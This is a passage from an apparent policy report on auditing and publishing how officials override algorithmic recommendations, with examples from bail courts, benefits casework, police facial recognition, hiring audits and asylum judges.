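The reporting duty has survived so far, but it may become narrower. An executive order published in the Federal Register (2026) in March told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to consider exempting more of the smaller banks from HMDA reporting. A statute sets the exemption threshold, so a court might find that the bureau cannot raise it by regulation, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Executive order seeks to promote mortgage lending by community and smaller banks* (2026). In July the bureau took its first concrete step under the order, requesting comments on other mortgage rules, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Seeks Comment on Changes to Mortgage Disclosure and Rescission Requirements* (2026). The filing instructions for 2027 data came out in November, with a deadline of 1 March 2028, according to National Law Review's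 *Filing Instructions Guide for 2027 HMDA Data Submission is Released* (2026).

Cost is the main argument for exempting small banks. The CFPB estimated that reporting in 2018 cost large lenders $0.47 per application and small lenders $42. The NCRC (2026), a coalition of community groups that relies heavily on the data and wants to keep them, cites these estimates.

The 2025 loan application records of about 4,768 lenders are already public, according to Mondaq's *2025 HMDA Modified Loan Application Register Data Published*, though the CFPB modifies them to protect privacy. The public version omits credit scores, so outsiders could not repeat the whole analysis.

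### Comparing groups of claimants

The benefits agency can ask the same question about its overrides. Suppose foreign nationals filed 1,500 of the 9,000 claims labeled "pay", and caseworkers order checks on 60 of those claims (4%) and on 120 of the other 7,500 (1.6%). The agency should first compare claims with similar scores and circumstances, because part of the difference may disappear, as it did with the mortgages.

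Unlike a bank, the agency knows what the checks found. Suppose they found errors in 12 of the 60 claims from foreign nationals (20%) and in 60 of the other 120 (50%). Caseworkers would seem to need less evidence before they check a foreign national. Economists call this comparison an outcome test. It can mislead because it compares averages, while bias shows most clearly in borderline cases. If a few citizens submitted obviously forged payslips, the citizens' average would be higher even if caseworkers treated every borderline claim alike. The agency should treat the result as a reason to read the 60 files, and the case records should include the caseworkers' reasons for ordering each check.

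### Judges who override risk scores

Outcomes are even harder to recover in bail decisions, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a partial solution in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Software there scores defendants on the risk that they will miss court or commit a new offence, and it recommends detention for those with the highest score for new offences. In 37,855 cases, judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, but they overrode 54% of those to detain and only 12% of those to release.

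The researchers compared each judge with the software at the same release rate. A judge who releases 90% of defendants will probably see more of them reoffend than one who releases 70%, even if she is just as good at judging risk. Her fair comparison is therefore a rule that releases the 90% with the lowest scores. The measure is

Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(software at the judge's release rate)

where *M* is the share of released defendants who miss court or are accused of a new offence. If Δ is positive, the judge's departures from the software's ranking made her decisions less accurate.

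Only the first of the two rates can be observed directly, because the rule would release some people whom the judge detained. To estimate the second, the researchers relied on the court's rota, which assigns judges to cases almost at random, so all judges see a similar mix of defendants. If one judge releases nearly everyone below a certain score, her cases show how that whole group behaves. Where no judge is that lenient, the researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%. Without this step, they could only have used best-case and worst-case assumptions about the detained defendants, which put the share of judges who did worse than the software anywhere between 0% and 98%.

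They used it to estimate that 90% of the judges in this court did worse than the software when they overrode it. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overriding at random. The remaining 10% did better than the software.

The better judges seem to have used information that the software lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which somebody had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

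Angelova and colleagues kept the main result when the *Review of Economic Studies* published the work in 2025. The result depends on the extrapolation and on the assumption that judges pursue only the aim the law allows, which is to prevent misconduct before trial. Most estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise to show which judges belong to the 10%. The benefits agency would have even less chance of ranking its caseworkers, who average seven overrides a year each. It could make group comparisons more reliable by assigning claims at random within each district and recording how it assigned them.

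### Showing the recommendation at random

The comparisons so far have been with a model that acts alone, but an agency may also want to know how its staff would do without a model. It cannot learn this from its records, because the recommendations influence the decisions. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail cases in which some judges' decisions came with algorithmic recommendations and others did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges have less to fear from a mistaken decision if the algorithm recommended it. Agreement with a recommendation is therefore not independent confirmation that it was right.

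A randomised trial can separate the two. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes one in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first to test in real courts how risk scores affect judges. The judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in about half of the cases, chosen at random. The PSA is a set of risk scores with a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant on a signed promise to return.

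Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed an updated version of the data and found that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 76% of cases where the judge had seen it and about 70% of cases where the judge had not. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, and showing the recommendation added only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Someone with records only of the cases where the judge saw the recommendation might have attributed all of the 76% agreement to the tool.

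Randomisation also gets round the missing outcomes. Let *g* be the share of defendants who would behave well if released without bail, which nobody knows. Let *s* be the share whom the judge released without bail and who did behave well, and *r* the share whom the judge released without bail and who did not. The judge required bail needlessly in *g* − *s* of cases, so the total share of wrong decisions is

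*r* + *g* − *s*

A random draw decided which cases came with the PSA, so *g* is the same in both groups, apart from chance. When the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's, *g* cancels, just as the unknown errors in the 8,820 claims cancelled for the benefits agency. They can therefore measure whether the PSA reduced mistakes without knowing how many mistakes there were.

It did not reduce them significantly. For two of the three kinds of misconduct, failure to appear and new violent crime, following the PSA automatically would have been worse than relying on the judge, with or without the PSA. Automatic use would have required cash bail from too many people who would have behaved well without bail.

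This result can be consistent with the finding that most judges did worse than the software, because the two studies made different comparisons. In the Dane County cases where the judge did not see the PSA's recommendation, the PSA recommended cash bail in 36% and the judge imposed it in 25%. The researchers counted that extra harshness against the tool. Angelova and colleagues removed any such difference by setting the software to release defendants at the same rate as each judge. The courts and the scoring systems also differed. Anyone who claims that people beat an algorithm, or the reverse, should therefore say whether both were allowed the same number of detentions, refusals or checks.

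A newer trial in Utah shows how much the setting matters. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests in four counties, again with the PSA shown to judges in randomly chosen cases. The judges were harsher than the tool. They imposed cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the PSA, and in 46.1% when they did. Overall agreement rose from about 42% to 48%, an increase similar to Wisconsin's but from a much lower starting point.

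The raw outcomes cannot show whether the judge or the tool was right. In the group without the PSA, 9.8% of defendants whom both the judge and the tool would release had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 14.0% of those whom the tool would release but the judge gave cash bail. The judges may have recognised the riskier defendants. But some of those given cash bail spent time in jail, where they could not be counted as reoffending, and for others the bail itself may have made reoffending more likely, for example by causing them to lose a job.

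Imai and colleagues argue that a risk score addresses only half of the decision, because it predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes. Defendants fall into four groups: those who will behave well whatever the judge does, those who will reoffend whatever the judge does, those whom bail prevents from reoffending, and those who reoffend only because of bail. The researchers propose scoring decisions by their likely effect across these groups, with explicit values for harms such as needless detention. They report that this can lead to substantively different conclusions about the same tool.

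To estimate those effects, the researchers had to assume that they knew everything that influenced the judges. This would be implausible in most courts, but the Utah judges decided from files alone, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files, including the police officer's account of the arrest. The assumption is more plausible when the record of what the judge saw is more complete, so the benefits agency has another reason to store the display with each case.

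The agency could run a smaller trial of its own by hiding the label on a random 2,000 of its 10,000 claims. With the label, its staff catch about 68 errors in every 2,000 claims. If they caught only 40 without it, the difference of 28 would have a 95% interval of roughly 14 to 43, which is enough to show that the model helps. The trial would need no extra audits, but the agency would also have to compare how many checks the two groups of claims needed. During the trial, staff would miss about 28 errors that they would have caught with the label.

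## Choosing what to publish

A public body can tell outsiders about an AI system through a register or a performance report. A register lists the system, its purpose and the law that permits it, so that people know there is a system to ask about. A performance report gives figures on what the system recommended, what staff then did and how often each was wrong. DWP has published a register entry for its Universal Credit advances model, in the form of a transparency record, and a partial performance report, in the form of a fairness assessment.

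### Systems missing from the register

Many public bodies do not publish a register, or even disclose whether they automate decisions. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates privacy and freedom of information, searched the websites of 23 government agencies whose legislation allows them to automate decisions. It was checking whether an ordinary person could find out, with a few simple searches, if an agency did so. According to OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, four agencies (17%) disclosed that they automate decisions. Nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any, and ten did not mention them. None had published a policy on when or how it automates decisions.

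The 17% is not a compliance rate, because some agencies that are allowed to automate decisions might not do it. OAIC did not ask the agencies which of them did, but looked for outside evidence such as press articles and independent reviews. The report's summary counts two more agencies as likely to automate decisions, while its appendix marks three. On that evidence, four of the six or seven agencies known or likely to automate decisions had disclosed it. It is not publicly known whether the other 16 or 17 automate decisions.

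One agency stated on its website that it does not use AI in decisions without human oversight. OAIC found from other documents that the agency automatically calculates fees in its online portal. The statement may well be true, since a fee calculator need not involve AI, but it would lead most readers to think that people make all the decisions. OAIC therefore wants agencies to list every type of automation they use, including simple calculators, and the decisions each type affects.

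From 10 December 2026, the privacy policies of Australian agencies and many businesses must disclose when they use software to make or largely determine decisions with serious consequences for people, as Mondaq explains. These disclosures will add to the register but will not produce performance figures. The public seems to want more. *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*, from techpartner.news, cites OAIC research in which 86% of Australians said government should report publicly on any technology it uses to inform decisions.

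### Four reporting practices

A performance report can show what the machine did, what people did, and how the two relate, such as how many of the machine's wrong recommendations staff followed. Four existing practices differ in which of these they show.

| Practice | Machine stage | Human stage | Can a reader join them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition, Metropolitan Police | Yes | Partly | Rarely |
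| Content moderation, EU platforms | Yes | Partly | Only for content the platform restricted |
| Prior authorisation, US insurers | No | Final result only | No |
| Hiring software, New York City | Yes, where the employer publishes an audit | No | No |

#### Facial recognition in London

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If two faces are similar enough, the software alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to speak to the person. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists, for each deployment, the place, watchlist size, similarity threshold, estimated number of faces and number of alerts. It also gives how many alerts were true or false, and how many led to an arrest, another outcome or no action.

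The rows for January to August 2026 add up to 240 deployments and 2,372 alerts. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) classed 13 of the alerts as false. Officers made 1,230 arrests, and 862 alerts led to no action. The Met's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts for the whole of 2025.

The Met divides false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which gives a very low rate. At Wood Green on 18 March, the cameras scanned about 31,360 faces and produced 22 alerts, two of them false. The published false alert rate was 0.006%, but 9% of the alerts were false. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objected to the Met's method in 2023, citing a 2020 deployment at Oxford Circus that produced seven false alerts and one genuine one from 8,600 faces. False alerts there made up 0.08% of faces scanned and 87.5% of alerts.

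Both rates are legitimate. A shopper who wants to know how likely the cameras are to mistake her for a suspect needs the rate per face. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the rate per alert, which was about 0.5%, or one in 180, for January to August 2026. The rate per face can be badly misleading on its own. The British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations and got one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. Its false alert rate was under 0.0002% per face, lower than the Met's, but 100% per alert. Neither rate counts the wanted people the cameras failed to flag.

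The officers' decisions are harder to follow. The Wood Green row lists 10 arrests, one other outcome and 11 alerts with no action, but it doesn't show whether officers dismissed those 11 alerts, lost the person in the crowd, or stopped someone and let them go. At Tooting on 26 March, 12 of 15 alerts ended in no action, while at Lewisham on 3 September only three of 14 did. The officers' judgement, the people on the watchlist or chance could each explain the difference.

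Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, counts 925 people whom officers stopped in 2025 without taking further action, and 1,130 arrests. Garbett is a Green Party member of the London Assembly and wants the Met to stop using the technology. If her 925 come from the "no action" column, officers may never have stopped some of these people. The Met's records may not show how many they stopped, because police need not make a record when they stop and speak to somebody, as the mayor told Garbett.

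The Met did link the two stages for one small group of cases, the 10 false alerts the system produced in the year to September 2025. Officers spoke to six of the people for less than five minutes each, did not stop the other four, and arrested none of the ten, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). These are the most useful figures in the Met's reporting because they show what officers did when the system was wrong. But ten cases are too few to show that the safeguard is reliable. By the Wilson method used earlier for the benefits agency's audit, no arrests in ten cases is compatible with a true arrest rate of up to 28% per false alert.

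Eight of the ten people were black, and the Met called the sample very small, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The result is still worrying, because if 40% of the passers-by had been black and the software had made mistakes at random, at least eight of the ten would be black only about 1% of the time. To settle the matter, the Met would have to publish the ethnic makeup of the watchlists and of the people who walked past the cameras, though it could only estimate the latter.

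The deployment record also contains gaps and inconsistencies. At King's Cross on 16 May there were three alerts and three arrests, but the Met classed none of the alerts as true or false. Three more alerts, at Streatham and Marble Arch, are also unclassified. At Kilburn Lane on 30 August, the record shows 39 outcomes from 38 alerts. These are probably clerical errors, and readers can find them only because the Met publishes figures for each deployment rather than just an annual total.

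Other information is missing. The Metropolitan Police said in reply to an information request that its tables do not include the type of crime, though it hopes to add it. The Met told the campaign group Statewatch that its next annual report, with results from fixed cameras in Croydon, would come out around October 2026 (Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*). The report had not appeared when the government announced plans for a facial recognition law (Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*). An audit by the Information Commissioner found that the Met does not officially record how many officers complete their training in live facial recognition (Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*).

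Still, the Met publishes more than many police forces could. Inspectors who examined searches of stored photographs, a separate use of facial recognition, found that forces often lacked the management information to judge how well these searches worked (Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026)). Without that information, those forces could not have published good figures.

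#### Content moderation in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except the smallest, to report on how they moderate content at least once a year, and the largest to report twice a year. All platforms that report must describe their automated moderation, give indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate, and say how many users complained and how often the platform reversed its decision. The largest must also break down accuracy by language and say how many moderators work in each. Since early 2026 the reports have had to follow a common template, which makes platforms easier to compare.

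However, the Act does not define the error rate. A platform could count only the removals it reverses after a complaint, which would give a low rate because most people never complain. It could instead have moderators recheck a random sample of removals, as the benefits agency does with unchecked claims. Readers cannot compare two platforms' error rates unless they know both used the same method.

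When platforms file a statement of reasons in the EU's public database, they must report whether software detected the content and whether software took part in the decision. An analyst can therefore partly link detection to decision, for example by counting the posts that software found and a person decided to remove. But platforms file statements only when they restrict something, so the database omits posts that software flagged and a moderator left up. Without those cases, nobody can use the database to work out how often moderators disagree with the software.

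#### Prior authorisation by US insurers

Many American insurers require a doctor to get their approval before a patient has a scan, an operation or other care. A federal rule required insurers that run certain government-funded plans, or sell plans on the federal insurance marketplace, to publish their first figures on these requests by 31 March 2026. The figures cover 2025 and exclude drugs. Insurers must report the percentages of requests they approved, refused and approved after an appeal, and the average and median time they took to decide.

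None of these figures shows whether software recommended a refusal or whether a doctor reviewed it. An insurer whose doctors study every file could publish the same percentages as one whose doctors sign refusals in batches. The rule would not have exposed Cigna's PxDx system in any case, because PxDx checks bills after treatment.

To interpret an appeal percentage, readers also need the number of refusals and the number of appeals. Suppose an insurer refuses 80 of 1,000 requests, patients appeal 10 of the refusals, and the insurer reverses eight. It lost 80% of the appeals, which suggests that many of the 70 refusals nobody appealed were wrong too, though they may not be wrong as often, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If the insurer reported only that it approved 0.8% of requests after an appeal, its error rate would seem negligible.

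#### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The main measure is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If software selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. For software that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

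The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require figures on what managers did with the recommendations. The software could have an impact ratio of 1.0 while managers rejected most of the women it selected. Managers could also be correcting the software's bias, and the audit would not show either case.

Few employers seem to publish anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants. As in Australia, this does not show how many employers broke the law, because an employer need not publish an audit if it uses no such software or judges that its software plays too small a part in its decisions. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. An employer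 with a poor audit also has a reason to decide that it is exempt, so the published audits may be better than average.

The city has done little to check whether companies comply. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

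The law is weak because employers judge for themselves how much their managers rely on the software, and whether anyone sees a report depends on that judgment. A duty to publish should apply whenever software makes a recommendation about a person, and the report should include the extent of human involvement among its findings.

### A one-page report for the benefits agency

The benefits agency can avoid most of these gaps by publishing separate figures for each combination of label and decision. The page below covers one year's claims and adds invented figures for appeals, long delays and missing records. Caseworkers initially refused or changed 384 claims after their checks. Claimants later had 42 of these decisions reversed, which leaves the 342 errors in the earlier tables.

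| Published line | Figure | Question the public can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and labels | 10,000 claims: 1,000 "check", 9,000 "pay" | How many people does the model single out? |
| Lenient overrides | 100 of 1,000 "check" labels (10%) | How often do staff spare someone a check? |
| Harsher overrides | 180 of 9,000 "pay" labels (2%) | How often do staff hold up a payment the model would have let through? |
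| Errors found by checks | "Check" label: 270 of 900 (30%); "pay" label: 72 of 180 (40%) | Were the delays justified, and who chose better? |
| Correct claims delayed | 738, of which 41 for more than a month | How many people waited for nothing, and how long? |
| Errors among claims paid unchecked | 2.2% (95% interval 1.2–4.0%), from audits of 541 claims | How much do the model and the staff both miss? |
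| Outcome not known | 8,379 claims | How much of this page is an estimate? |
| Internal reviews | 90 requested, 30 decisions reversed | Is it worth asking for a review? |
| Tribunal appeals | 24 decided, 12 won by claimants | Does the agency correct its own mistakes first? |
| Missing records | 59 of the 1,180 claims that need a full record (5%) | Could an auditor check these figures? |
| Changes to the model | 12 January: threshold for "check" lowered from 0.75 to 0.70 | Did the figures change because the model did? |

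The page reports overrides in each direction separately, so that a claimants' charity can see whether staff have become more lenient or harsher.

The line on errors found by checks links the machine and human stages, so a reader can work out that staff delayed 108 correct claims the model had labelled "pay" and another 630 by following its "check" labels. The page would also let an MP answer two of the three questions Ben Spencer put to DWP, about the number of referrals and the share upheld. His third question, about protected characteristics, needs a further line comparing groups, such as how often caseworkers override "pay" labels for foreign nationals and for other claimants. After reading the files behind any difference, the agency should add what it found.

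The records may not be missing at random, because caseworkers who skip the written reason may also skip the review. If the agency left these 59 claims out of its percentages, the figures could improve as the record-keeping got worse. The agency should keep them in the totals and show how many there are.

The line on model changes lets readers compare one year with the next. Lowering the threshold makes the model label more claims "check", so the number of checks can rise even if claimants and caseworkers behave as before. The Met's record is good here because every row shows the threshold, which stayed at 0.64 from January to early September 2026. Publishing a threshold does not tell fraudsters how to stay below it, because they don't know how the model scores their claims.

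The page omits the agreement rate and the accuracy, because a press officer would be tempted to put these flattering figures in the headline.

A claimant with a good reason for appealing late may not reach the tribunal until 20 months after the model labelled her claim. The agency should therefore publish a provisional page a few months after the year ends, with the number of reviews and appeals still open. Otherwise the public might learn of a faulty threshold two years late. The agency should publish a final page once those reviews and appeals have closed, so that the published figures include the cases that took longest to resolve.

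### Published rates become targets

People who know they will be judged by a figure try to improve it, and the easiest way may not be to do the job better. Suppose newspapers call the agency's caseworkers rubber stamps because they override only 2.8% of labels, and managers respond by demanding 5%. The caseworkers could get the 220 extra overrides they need by ordering checks on "pay" claims chosen at random. About 2% of "pay" claims contain an error, so the checks would find four or five errors and delay payment to about 215 people whose claims had none.

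Readers would see this on the published page, because the share of harsher overrides that found an error would fall from 40% to about 19%. The agency should therefore never publish an override rate without the results of the overrides.

Caseworkers could also manipulate the results. If managers wanted a higher share of successful checks, staff might order only the most obvious ones. Suppose they dropped 100 of their 180 extra checks and let 30 more errors through. The success rate of the remaining 80 would rise to 53%. The error rate among unchecked claims would rise only from 2.2% to 2.5%, far too little for an audit of this size to detect in one year. The best clue would be the fall in harsher overrides from 180 to 80. Publishing several figures together makes manipulation harder but cannot rule it out.

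A force could also improve its published accuracy just by choosing busier streets, because the false alert rate is divided by the number of faces scanned. One false alert at Cricklewood on 3 August gave the Met a rate of 0.028%, because the cameras scanned only 3,500 faces there. The same mistake on Tottenham Court Road, where they scanned 55,970 faces on 23 April, would have given a rate about 16 times lower. Likewise, a force could increase arrests by adding names to the watchlist. The Met's watchlists grew from about 16,800 names in early January to about 18,500 in early September, and Garbett compares its approach to a fishing trawler. The published rows allow outsiders to notice this growth and ask about it, but they do not show that the Met was chasing better figures. There are innocent explanations, such as more people being wanted.

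Cigna's scorecards put pressure on its doctors even though the public never saw them, so secrecy would not remove the problem. The agency can limit gaming by setting no target for overrides, having software choose the claims to audit, and settling its definitions before the year starts. If it changes a definition, it should publish that year's figures under both the old and the new one. Otherwise it could halve its reported errors by excluding small ones.

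### Averages can hide a serious failure

In February 2024 the Met's cameras wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to someone on the watchlist. South East Londoner reported that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, even though he showed them several identity documents. The Met's figures would count this as one false alert with no arrest. He later challenged the Met's policy in the High Court and lost.

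Thompson's experience is compatible with everything the Met has published about false alerts. In July 2026, a motion in the London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) cited 12 false alerts and no false arrests among more than three million faces as a sign that the technology is "incredibly accurate". That may well be true, but a count of false arrests doesn't measure the harm to Thompson, which came from officers continuing to trust the alert after seeing evidence against it.

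The average delay of nine days on the benefits agency's page could hide a similar case. Of the 738 people whose correct claims the agency delayed, most may have waited a few days while one lost her home. The page therefore also reports that 41 people waited more than a month. The agency should also count serious harms that follow a wrongful delay, such as an eviction or a missed medical treatment. It should define these harms in advance so that managers cannot argue for excluding individual cases.

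Even then the agency will miss people who never tell it what happened to them. It can find some of them by contacting everyone in the group of 41, which would take a caseworker a few days. It should send each serious case, with the full record, to an oversight body, because a public account of an eviction could easily identify the tenant. The claimant can still tell her own story, as Thompson did.

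Individual stories, by contrast, can't show patterns across cases. Thompson's case shows how badly a false alert can go, but it couldn't have shown that eight of ten people wrongly flagged in a later year were black.

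## Whether to report on named officials

The benefits agency's one-page report combines the work of 40 caseworkers, so a claimant cannot tell from it whether another caseworker would have paid her at once. The agency could publish each caseworker's override rates by name, publish rates by district, or show individual rates only to supervisors.

Supporters of naming officials argue that an official who delays someone's rent money is using public power and should answer for it. They also argue that claimants with the same facts deserve the same treatment, and that checking this requires figures for each official. Opponents fear harassment and expect officials to decide with their own statistics in mind. Managers could also use the figures to police staff, as Cigna did with its monthly scorecards. Most experience with naming decision-makers comes from courts.

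### Asylum judges in the United States

TRAC, a non-profit research project, publishes reports on individual American immigration judges, who decide asylum claims alone. A single refusal rate for the San Francisco court would have hidden large differences between its judges. One refused 1.3% of claims and another refused 91.6%, according to Punjab Outlook's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*, which reprints TRAC's analysis of six years of data to September 2024.

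TRAC reports on a judge only after the judge has made at least 100 decisions. In the latest edition, announced in TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), 217 of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases that year had decided too few to be included. Each report compares the judge with others in the same court and across the country, and describes how many applicants had lawyers and which countries the applicants came from. TRAC explains that when a court assigns cases at random, differences between its judges' decisions probably reflect, at least in part, the judges themselves.

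Even 100 decisions give only a rough estimate of a judge's refusal rate. TRAC reports on a judge who decided 101 claims, granting asylum in four and other relief in six. If he refused the other 91, the Wilson interval for his refusal rate runs from about 83% to 95%. That is too wide to rank him against a colleague who refuses 88% of claims, but it clearly separates him from the San Francisco judge, who refuses 1.3%.

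Researchers studying criminal sentences had to work out which judge imposed each one, because the US Sentencing Commission leaves judges' names out of its public data. *JUSTFAIR* combined those data with records from the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' electronic filing system and Wikipedia. The resulting free database links defendants and their sentences to judges in nearly 600,000 records from 2001 to 2018. Some of the links may be wrong, since the researchers inferred them. But the project shows that leaving names out of a dataset may make comparing officials laborious without preventing it.

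Immigration judges also show how vulnerable officials who decide cases can be to their employer. They work for the Justice Department, and TRAC counts 279 who resigned or lost their jobs in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, equal to about 38% of the number employed at the end of 2024. Of another 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout 2021 to 2026, three-quarters refused asylum in a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021. Fear of dismissal may have contributed to the increase, but policies and caseloads changed too.

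The government holds the records, so it could find lenient judges without TRAC's reports. Publishing the reports let outsiders see that judges who stayed had become stricter. The totals in EOIR's *Asylum Decisions*, which name no judge, show refusals rising from 38,526 in 2024 to 82,263 in 2025. Nobody could tell from those totals alone whether existing judges had changed or new ones had replaced them.

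### The French ban

French courts usually leave judges' names in the rulings they put online, but anyone who uses those names to compare judges commits a crime. Article 33 of a law of 23 March 2019 forbids reusing identity data about judges, prosecutors and court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their real or supposed professional practices. Article 226-18 of the Penal Code sets the penalty at up to five years in prison. Researchers may still compare whole courts, but because the ban covers effects as well as purposes, they could break it without intending to rank anyone.

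The Constitutional Council upheld the ban. According to its decision, reprinted by France's highest administrative court (Conseil d'État, 2021), Parliament wanted to prevent profiling that could lead to pressure on judges or help litigants choose a favourable court.

Jacques-Henri Stahl, in a commentary reprinted alongside the decision, doubts that such profiles would mean much in France anyway. Many French judges decide in panels and deliberate in secret, so outsiders do not know who favoured which result. The president of a chamber also signs its orders rejecting inadmissible claims, so software that counted signatures would make the president look harsher than the other judges. USM (2025), a judges' union, likewise objects that statistics on individual judges ignore changes in who sits on the panel. This objection hardly applies to TRAC, which covers judges who sit alone, but it would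 apply at the benefits agency if a supervisor had to sign other people's decisions.

The ban does little to prevent harassment, because someone who wants to threaten a judge needs only one ruling with her name on it, not the hundreds a researcher needs to detect unequal treatment. *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (Ludet, 2025) describes insults and threats against named judges, mostly on social media. Ludet's working group recommended almost unanimously that courts remove the names of judges, clerks and lawyers before publication and offer fuller versions to professional users under licence.

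The government put a version of this proposal into a criminal justice bill, and the National Assembly deleted it in the summer of 2026. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° 26*, argued that well-funded companies could reconstruct the missing information, while citizens and independent researchers would lose access. *JUSTFAIR* suggests that reconstruction is possible, but it also shows that researchers can do it. On the other side, the developer of SupraLegem, a tool for analysing French rulings, had told an earlier official inquiry that judges' names added nothing to his kind of analysis and invited misuse (pommedeterresautee, in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*). The final text of the bill, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi sur la justice criminelle et le respect des victimes* (2026), leaves the 2019 arrangement in place.

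### How chance produces outliers

A caseworker decides far fewer comparable cases than a judge in TRAC's reports. Suppose each of the agency's 40 caseworkers sees 25 "check" labels a year, and each has the same 10% chance of overriding any one of them. The probability that a caseworker overrides five or more is

1 − Σ C(25, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(25−*k*), summed over *k* from 0 to 4, which is about 0.098

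About four caseworkers will therefore override at least 20% of their "check" labels, twice the average, and about three will override none. A newspaper could call the first group reckless and the second rubber stamps, although all 40 caseworkers decide cases in the same way.

A *funnel plot* helps readers avoid this mistake. It is a chart with the number of cases on the horizontal axis and the rate on the vertical axis, and each caseworker is a dot. Two curved lines mark how far chance alone would usually move a rate *p* in *n* cases:

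*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The lines get closer together as *n* grows, which gives the chart its funnel shape. The formula is inaccurate when there are only 25 cases, so the ranges below come from exact binomial probabilities.

| Whose rate | "Check" labels | Usual range if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One caseworker, one year | 25 | 0–24% |
| One caseworker, four years | 100 | 5–16% |
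| One district, one year | 250 | 6–14% |

All four "reckless" caseworkers would probably fall inside the lines. In *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2005), David Spiegelhalter recommended these charts for comparing hospitals. He also drew wider lines at 99.8%, because a chart with many dots will have a few outside the 95% lines by chance.

The plot protects people from false accusations but misses many real differences. A caseworker whose true override rate for "check" labels is 20% would land outside the 95% lines in only about 22% of years. With four years of data, the chance of this rises to about 81%, but by then the agency may have changed the model, its threshold or its guidance.

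Caseworkers may also receive different kinds of claims. Suppose half the "check" labels concern earnings, and caseworkers override 16% of those because a payslip often settles the matter. The other half concern addresses, and caseworkers override 4% of those. At these rates, a caseworker with 20 earnings claims and five address claims would override an average of 20 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.04 = 3.4 labels. If she overrides five, her adjusted rate is 5 ÷ 3.4 × the overall rate of 10%, or about 15%. A colleague with the opposite mix would override an average of 1.6, so if he also overrides five, his adjusted rate is about 31%.

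This adjustment for *case mix* works only for differences that the agency recorded. It should also use only facts that existed before the caseworker opened the claim, since adjusting for her own notes could hide the behaviour being examined. The dates of the decisions matter too. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that judges granted 38.2% of claims in August 2024 and 19.2% a year later, so a judge who heard most of her cases recently may look harsh in a six-year average.

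### What report cards did to surgery

Doctors' results have been published for longer than those of most officials. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass operations for individual surgeons and hospitals, adjusted for how ill the patients were. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. It used hospital spending on each patient in the year before treatment as a sign of how ill they had been.

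After publication began, more patients had bypass operations, but the increase was among healthier people. Sicker heart attack patients had worse outcomes, and the researchers concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run. Surgeons and hospitals apparently did not trust the adjustment to protect them if they took on a difficult patient.

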